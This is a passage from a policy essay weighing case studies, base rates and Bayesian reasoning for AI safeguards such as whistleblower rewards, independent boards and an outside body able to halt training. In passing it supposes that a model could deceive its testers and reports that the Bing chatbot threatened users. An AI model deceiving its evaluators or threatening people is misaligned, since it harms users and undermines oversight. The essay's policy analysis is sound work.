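The finding about legal protection is weaker than the one about money. The study measured each group's share of the frauds that came to light, so a rise in one group's share reduces what is left for the others. After the scandals, new accounting standards gave auditors more responsibility, and their share rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Employees could therefore have come forward more often without increasing their share. The data also cover only about two years under the new law. Like any study of exposed frauds, this one leaves out frauds that nobody caught, so it can't show how likely an employee is to report one.

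The data refine the Enron lesson for AI rules and partly contradict it. California's SB 53 protects staff from retaliation but doesn't pay them for reporting. Its penalties cannot exceed $1 million per violation, so it would be hard to fund a large reward from them. At the healthcare rates, a whistleblower would get at most $300,000 per violation, which may be less than a senior AI researcher would lose by leaving. European fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, so a company with €10 billion in revenue could owe €300 million. A 15 per cent reward would then be €45 million, but the European rules don't offer rewards either.

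An employee who reports fraud can usually point to a broken law, but an AI researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous may have only a judgement that colleagues dispute. If the company has broken no rule, there is no fine from which to pay a reward. Rewards would therefore work best for breaches that are easy to define, such as hiding a test result or failing to report an incident.

### Independent boards

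After Enron, reformers also wanted boards to have more independent directors, meaning people who neither work for the company nor do much business with it. American stock exchanges soon required most directors to be independent. But most of Enron's directors were already outsiders, so the case was poor evidence for the reform.

*Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) combined 54 studies of board composition and found little evidence of a systematic link with companies' financial results. However, companies in trouble may appoint outside directors to reassure investors, which would hide a real benefit of having them.

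Financial results are also the wrong measure for an AI company if the point of an independent board is to protect the public. *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012), which covers 296 financial firms in 30 countries, is more relevant. Firms with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis, apparently because they raised more new capital. Raising capital in a crisis reduces the value of existing shares but makes a bank less likely to fail, which protects the people it owes money to. So a board that looked worse to shareholders may have been safer for everyone else. This is encouraging for people designing AI rules, although the study concerned banks, whose regulators were also pressing them to raise capital.

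In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which answered to a non-profit organisation and not to investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Some people concluded that AI companies need stronger boards, others that boards with so much independence are dangerous, and the episode can't settle which lesson is right. It does show that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little effect if employees can leave and take the company's value with them. That possibility would not show up in averages over ordinary companies.

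### Rules written after disasters

Many safety rules followed a disaster, and some reformers expect AI law to develop the same way. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues, contains ten case studies of what governments did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) point out that some crises, such as Hurricane Katrina, led to no significant new regulation, while some important rules, such as the American acid rain programme of 1990, did not follow a crisis. The book mostly covers cases in which rules did change, so it is better evidence of how rules change after a crisis than of how often they do.

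Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists conditions that help make a reform significant instead of cosmetic: the government had already worked on a reform that opponents had blocked, the harm was severe and had clear victims and villains, and people thought it could happen to them. The conditions don't include how well the problem was diagnosed. The process also often takes a decade or more. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, lists possible responses, including new staff, more monitoring, stricter standards, heavier penalties, research funding and a reorganised agency.

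The United States chose reorganisation after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which an oil rig exploded, killing 11 workers and spilling about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. One agency, the Minerals Management Service, had leased the seabed, enforced safety rules and collected the government's oil revenue. Within a month, the interior secretary announced that he would split it up because its missions conflicted, as an agency earning money from drilling would not want to stop it.

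Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, a chapter of *Policy Shock*, found several problems with this account:

- The government had created the agency in 1982 in response to an earlier scandal, over unpaid oil revenue. Investigators blamed that failure partly on functions being scattered, so the remedy was to combine several of them.
- The agency's revenue and safety divisions were already separate, with offices in different states. The staff who notoriously accepted gifts from oil companies worked on revenue.
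- None of the reform bills that Congress considered in the years before the spill would have broken up the agency, and some would have merged it with others.
- The split did little to change how the staff worked with each other.

Carrigan puts more weight on political pressure to drill. Agency staff testified at 22 congressional hearings on offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009. After the spill there were 13 hearings in 2010, seven in 2011 and three in 2012. Public opinion also recovered quickly. Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those who disagreed by 15 points in March 2010 and by 18 points a year later.

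Some comparative evidence supports the official diagnosis. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan found that American agencies which combine regulation with other tasks perform worse on average. But he thought this might come from difficulty coordinating the tasks as well as from conflicts between them, and splitting an agency makes coordination harder. He doubted the split would do much to prevent another spill.

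In this case, a reformer who relied on the fiasco story would have been confident that promotion and regulation should be separated, but the comparison hardly supports that remedy. The case is directly relevant to Europe's AI Office, which both enforces the AI Act and promotes the use of AI. Separating the two jobs may be sensible, but the larger problem in the American case seems to have been that for 14 years almost nobody in Congress asked about safety.

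Rules that do change behaviour can still weaken as memories of the disaster behind them fade. After the 2008 crash, governments made banks hold more capital to absorb losses. Giannetti (2026) reports that the United States has since moved to relax some of these requirements, while Switzerland has proposed much stricter ones for its largest bank, UBS. The European Union is raising requirements for many large banks while trying to simplify the rules. Designers who expect an AI disaster to produce good law should therefore ask who will defend that law 15 years later.

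Carrigan makes a case for symbolic reform. If public alarm is going to fade within a year, a dramatic gesture that changes little may stop legislators from writing that alarm into law before people know what they want. This argument is reasonable for drilling, where the country had decades of experience to return to, but weaker for AI, where the risk may grow while politicians wait.

*Policy Shock* favours a different way to learn from disasters, through a permanent body of expert investigators. Balleisen gives the US National Transportation Safety Board and the Dutch Safety Board as models, and says that such bodies need independence, legal powers, money and a way to track whether anyone adopts their recommendations. AI incident laws have so far concentrated on collecting reports. California's SB 53 has incidents reported to the state's emergency office but does not set up a board to investigate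 their causes.

### How far the data reach

These studies measured injuries, false pollution readings and accounting frauds, which are common enough to count and individually do limited damage. The disasters that worry AI regulators are rare or have never happened. If ten frontier developers each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, the expected number of disasters over ten years would be one. Inspections that reduced the risk by 9.4 per cent, as inspections in California did for injuries, would lower that number to about 0.9, and no comparison of records could detect the difference.

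Measures that reduce small harms may not reduce large ones by the same proportion. An inspector who makes a factory install machine guards prevents cut fingers but not explosions. Similarly, an AI evaluator might become good at finding rude or biased answers but miss a model's ability to deceive its testers.

The regulators in these studies also knew what to look for. Gujarat's limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, which any competent laboratory could measure. California's inspectors enforced detailed rules based on long experience of how machines injure people. There is no agreed limit for how dangerous an AI model may be, and experts still argue about how to measure the danger, so even an honest, well-paid auditor can't report it accurately.

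This objection is weaker for the intermediate steps. Duflo and colleagues could tell whether auditors were lying without waiting to see who fell ill from the pollution. A regulator could assign evaluators to some AI releases at random, let developers choose them for others, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. If the difference in false reports were as large as in Gujarat, 29 per cent against 5, about 80 audits would give a good chance of detecting it. These would probably be audits of updates and smaller models.

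## How to weigh the three kinds of evidence

A government that has to decide this year whether to impose a safeguard on AI companies can't wait for trials of that kind. It has a few famous failures, some base rates whose reference classes people dispute, and comparisons from other industries. Each is useful for a different job. Case studies are best at finding mechanisms, such as a warning that stops with a project's advocate, and at showing that something can happen. Base rates set the scale, because they show how much harm there is to prevent. Comparisons help a designer choose among designs, for example between auditors whom the company pays and auditors whom a central fund pays. A designer can combine them in five steps:

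1. State the claim that the lesson supports, and its rivals.
2. Judge the likelihood ratio, which shows how strongly the evidence favours the claim over a rival.
3. Count each case once, however many authors have retold it.
4. Check whether the lesson would hold at an AI company.
5. Add the base rate and any comparative data, then set the expected benefit against the cost.

### The claim and its rivals

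In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman (2017) show how to apply Bayes' rule to a single case study. They advise against comparing an explanation simply with its negation. Suppose the police find a suspect's glove at the scene of a murder. We can't say how probable that is if someone else did it without specifying who. A stranger probably wouldn't have had the glove, but a bitter ex-spouse who wanted to frame the suspect might.

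Fairfield's research shows how much the weight of evidence depends on which rival explanation it is tested against. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that favoured the rich. Fairfield thinks it gave way because the president had publicly tied the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. People in the governing coalition told her that they had considered ending the subsidy several times before, but had dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. One rival explanation is that Chile's party system encourages compromise. Fairfield and Charman judge the coalition's account about 1,000 times more probable if Fairfield's explanation is true than if this one is, because the party system had been the same all along. Another rival explanation is that the right's wealthy supporters by then held fewer of the assets that earned the subsidy. They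 judge the same account only about twice as probable under Fairfield's explanation as under that one.

An outside body able to halt training might prevent AI disasters, or it might make no difference because it would never learn of the danger in time. The *Challenger* case barely helps us decide between these possibilities, since the engineers' warning did not even reach NASA's own final approvers. A third possibility is that a company's staff would become less careful once they could leave the hard decisions to outsiders. A disaster that happened without an outside body provides no evidence about this.

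### Judging the ratio

Fairfield and Charman suggest judging a ratio by imagining that each explanation in turn is true and asking how surprising the evidence would then be. For testimony, they treat the evidence as the fact that a particular person made a statement, since the statement itself may be false. For example, the launch director said that the temperature information would have stopped the *Challenger* launch. He would say so if it were true, but a director who would have launched anyway also had a strong reason to say it after seven people had died, so his statement is weak evidence. Dulles's handwritten notes on the Bay of Pigs are better evidence, because he had little reason to write down something so awkward for the CIA unless he believed it.

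Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring evidence in decibels, the unit of loudness. A likelihood ratio of 10 counts as 10 decibels, 100 as 20 and 1,000 as 30, so a researcher can add the decibels for each piece of evidence instead of multiplying the ratios. The smallest change in sound that people notice is about 3 decibels, or a ratio of 2. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence of about 30 decibels as decisive.

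A famous fiasco usually falls far short of that as evidence for a general rule. So many disasters are on record that a reformer looking for one that an outsider could have stopped will probably find it, whether or not outsiders usually help. If the chance of finding such a case is 90 per cent if outsiders usually help and 60 per cent if they don't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, or less than 2 decibels. The same case can be close to decisive for the weaker claim that a certain kind of failure is possible.

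### Counting each case once

Accounts that repeat the same witnesses don't corroborate one another, because under Bayes' rule each new account counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones. Fairfield and Charman imagine a researcher who hears a story from an informant and then finds it in a newspaper printed seven months earlier. The informant may have read the newspaper, so the article adds less than it would have on its own. In the Chilean study, a finance official and the former president both said that the argument about inequality had forced the opposition to act. Fairfield and Charman count the two statements as one piece of evidence, because members of the same government would have discussed it and come to share a view.

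The ratio is close to 1 for a retelling that relies on the same testimony as earlier accounts. A later account deserves weight of its own when its author adds new evidence, as Vaughan did by reading NASA's engineering records. It also deserves a little weight if the author started with a different theory and reached the same finding.

### Moving a result to a new setting

A well-run comparison can still mislead a designer who applies its result in a different setting. Hardie and Cartwright (2012) explain in *Evidence alone is not enough* that small classes raised reading scores in Tennessee but not in California. California cut class sizes quickly and on a large scale, so it had to hire less experienced teachers and take rooms away from other activities that helped children learn. They also describe a programme that gave mothers food, or money for it, and taught them about nutrition. It left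 children better fed in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu but had no effect in Bangladesh, where the mother-in-law often controls the family's food.

Cartwright, in *Evidence*, a collection of her papers on the philosophy of policy, argues that inferring a measure will work here because it worked elsewhere depends on three claims: the measure contributed to the result there, it can play the same part here, and the supporting factors it needs are present here. A randomised trial supports only the first. She also warns that a conclusion can be no more secure than its least secure premise, so an argument with nine true premises and one false one does not make its conclusion 90 per cent probable.

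The Bangladeshi failure suggests describing a success in more general terms before copying it. "Give the food to whoever controls it" might have worked where "give the food to the mother" failed. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest after a central fund paid them and plants could no longer choose them. Such a fund might not be enough for AI evaluators, because they also depend on the developer for access to the model. The general lesson is that auditors must not depend on the company they audit, which for AI probably means the regulator should arrange access as well as pay.

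An outside body able to halt training needs its own supporting factors: prompt information from inside the company, staff who can interpret it, orders that take effect quickly, and a company that cannot continue the work elsewhere. Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, also advise designers to list what could weaken each step. In their example, Barbados taxed sugary drinks to raise their prices, but manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks and did not need to raise prices as much. Similarly, if the body's powers covered only training runs above a certain size, a developer might split one large run into several small ones.

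Scholars who use Bayesian methods disagree about how easily findings apply to other cases. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) admires the book in which Fairfield and Charman later developed their method, but suspects that generalising is often more complicated than their examples suggest. In the same symposium, the political scientist Alan Jacobs objects more sharply that their method takes a conclusion about protest in Vietnam and the Philippines and applies it to every country the hypothesis covers. If someone reworded the hypothesis to cover all autocracies, the same evidence would support it just as strongly.

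Fairfield and Charman reply that a generalisation must be tested against a rival hypothesis, such as that one cause operates in the countries already studied and a different one elsewhere. More evidence from those countries fits both hypotheses equally well. By the same reasoning, ten more cases from spaceflight and nuclear power would not help show that AI companies behave the same way. Only evidence from AI companies, or from firms that share whatever feature might make AI companies different, could show that.

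### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government is considering setting up an outside body that can halt the training of dangerous AI models. Without it, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that costs $100 billion, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the body works, it cuts that chance by a quarter and saves $250 million a year on average. If it doesn't, it saves nothing. Officials initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that it works, so the expected benefit is $75 million a year.

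They then read about a fiasco that such a body might have prevented and judge the likelihood ratio to be 1.5. The odds rise from 30:70 to 45:70. Later they get comparative data from other industries with a ratio of 3, and the odds rise to 135:70.

| Stage | Belief that the body works | Expected yearly benefit | If it costs $50m a year | If it costs $120m a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | $75m | Worth it | Not worth it |
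| Add the case lesson | 39% | $98m | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Add the comparative data | 66% | $165m | Worth it | Worth it |

The case lesson changes the estimate but does not change either decision. If officials mistakenly counted three accounts of the same fiasco as three separate lessons, their belief would rise to 59 per cent and the benefit to $148 million, and they would approve the expensive body without any comparative data.

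The ratio of 3 already allows for doubt about whether the data apply to AI. Suppose that, if AI companies behave like the firms in the study, a favourable result is 90 per cent likely when the body would work for AI and 10 per cent likely when it wouldn't, a ratio of 9. If AI companies don't behave like those firms, the result is 30 per cent likely either way. With even odds on whether they do, the chances average 60 and 20 per cent, which lowers the ratio to 3.

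The base rate matters more than either piece of evidence. If the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 5,000, the rate of core melts per reactor, even a body certain to work would save only $5 million a year. If it were 1 in 12, roughly the rate at which orbital launches fail, the body would be worth $625 million a year even without evidence from any cases. Officials who argue about the lesson of *Challenger* may be disagreeing about how likely a disaster is.

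The example also shows when to wait for more evidence. Cartwright and colleagues say this depends on how costly a wrong decision is compared with learning more. Suppose the officials have read the case but not yet seen the comparative data. An unfavourable result would lower their belief to 24 per cent and the benefit to $61 million, so the $50 million body would be worth its cost whatever the data showed. Waiting a year for the data would lose a net benefit of about $48 million. For the $120 million body, the data could change the decision. There is about a 36 per cent chance that they will be favourable, and the body would then be worth $45 million a year more than it costs. It would therefore be worth paying up to $16 million for a study, even if the government counted only the first year.

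### Whether anyone should trust such numbers

Cartwright and colleagues grade evidence in words such as "weak" and "strong", because policymakers often have no good grounds for the numbers that Bayesian methods need. Fairfield and Charman share some of this worry, and warn that numbers may hide ambiguity behind "false precision", especially when the evidence points in different directions and a small change in one estimate could reverse the conclusion. Their formal analysis of the Chilean case alone was longer than the original article, which covered that case and three others. In their experience, a day or two of intensive teaching isn't enough to learn the method, and people's reasoning may get worse before it gets better.

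They still think the numbers help to find out why people disagree, which is a good reason to use them in government. The $120 million body is worth building if its chance of working is above 48 per cent, and the $50 million body if its chance is above 20 per cent. Officials can usefully argue about whether the chance is above or below those thresholds without an exact figure. But the starting belief can decide the result. An official who began at 10 per cent would reach only 33 per cent after all the evidence and still refuse the $120 million body, while one who began at 60 per cent would approve it before seeing any evidence. A government that publishes such a calculation should therefore show it for several starting beliefs.

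### The charge that demanding evidence means delay

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce ineffective or harmful policies and waiting may leave society vulnerable. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more worried about waiting, and argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries have often called for more evidence to avoid regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these quotations beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, and challenge readers to guess which is which.

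The resemblance is striking, but it is weak evidence that today's sceptics are wrong, because Casper and colleagues chose debates in which the people who asked for more evidence turned out to be wrong.

Their argument that the evidence is skewed is stronger. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents may turn up in court. Harms that are hard to measure also get less study. A lack of evidence of danger therefore isn't very reassuring. If a company would disclose a serious near miss only 20 per cent of the time, its silence would be 80 per cent probable after a near miss and certain if there had been none, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 in favour of safety.

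Casper and colleagues also use *Challenger*, but they wrongly write that nine successful launches led engineers to neglect safety warnings. *Challenger* itself had flown nine times, but the shuttle fleet had flown 24, and the engineers at Thiokol were the ones who gave the warning. Their point that a good record can mislead people still holds. But a designer who relied on their account might write a rule to make engineers more careful, when the real problem was that managers overruled them.

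Their main proposal is to hold two kinds of rule to different standards of evidence. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules limit how developers work, as nutrition labelling requirements do for food companies. They argue that a shortage of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of the most capable models, risk assessments by outsiders and incident reports. By their count, the only one the United States had fully adopted by February 2025 was a government institute that studies AI risks. California has since required incident reports and protected whistleblowers.

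This puts Casper and colleagues closer to their opponents than the quotations suggest. One of their targets is a 2024 article in which 17 researchers ask for a high standard of evidence only when policy is "highly committal". Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had business ties the article did not disclose, which is a reason to check its argument but doesn't make it wrong. In the invented example, both sides could accept the $50 million body and ask for better data before paying $120 million. A power to halt training is also a substantive rule by Casper and colleagues' definition, so their argument gives more support to the reports the body would need than to the power itself.

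They take the burden of these duties too lightly. They say that, for a duty to register large models, the risk of unnecessary paperwork is "practically negligible" beside the dangers of AI. That may be true of registration, but 15 duties together would take up the time of safety staff who look for real problems, and a report that no official reads produces no evidence. Each measure should therefore specify who will use the information and what question it will help answer.

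### The charge that AI has no base rate

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They conclude that policymakers should avoid basing commitments on speculative estimates. If they are right, no government could justify the 1 per cent in the example.

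One reply is that a government can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate the risk. If it is 39 per cent confident that the $50 million body works, the body pays for itself when the yearly chance of the disaster is above about 1 in 200. A government that turns it down to save money is acting as if the chance were lower. It only needs to judge whether the chance is more likely to be above or below 1 in 200, which is easier than choosing a number.

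But this reply is only partly convincing, because the possible reference classes give rates on both sides of 1 in 200 and reasonable people can disagree about which to use. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a good case against large, permanent spending that depends on one disputed rate, but a much weaker case against measures that would be worth having at almost any rate. For example, incident reports help with common faults even if no catastrophe is coming, and they start to supply the data that Narayanan and Kapoor complain is missing. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends rules that would make sense in several plausible futures.

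### The charge that vivid cases lock in the wrong fix

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* also warns that early action may entrench weak or badly calibrated measures. Rules drawn from fiascos seem especially vulnerable to this, because a vivid story often comes with a particular remedy. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, for example, the remedy was to break up the American offshore drilling agency. Once a new agency has staff, a budget and a founding story, few politicians will want to close it.

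Delay can also lock things in, as it did with the internet's weak security. Bommasani and colleagues want AI rules that governments can revise. For example, many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues want a way to change that threshold as the technology develops, and to replace computing power with another measure if it stops being a good guide.

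The invented example shows the value of being able to reverse a decision. Suppose the officials have read the case but have no comparative data, so the $120 million body has an expected benefit of $98 million. If they built it and kept it for ten years regardless of the results, they would expect to lose about $220 million. Suppose they instead ran it for one year as a trial as informative as the comparative study, and closed it if the result was bad. They would expect to lose about $22 million in the first year but gain about $120 million over the ten years, because they would keep the body only if it looked worthwhile.

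The calculation assumes that the government would close the body after a bad result. If the body had more than about a 35 per cent chance of surviving one, the trial would not be worth starting. The lock-in objection is therefore right about any country where temporary agencies usually become permanent. A partial answer is a sunset clause, under which the body expires on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it. The body's supporters then have to produce evidence for keeping it, instead of its critics having to find the votes to abolish it.

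A one-year trial is far too short to detect a cut in a 1 per cent risk, but it could show whether the supporting factors are present. The government could arrange for a developer to plant a known dangerous fault in a small training run without telling the body's staff, then record whether they heard about it, recognised it and stopped the run in time. Ten such drills in a year would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether warnings get through.
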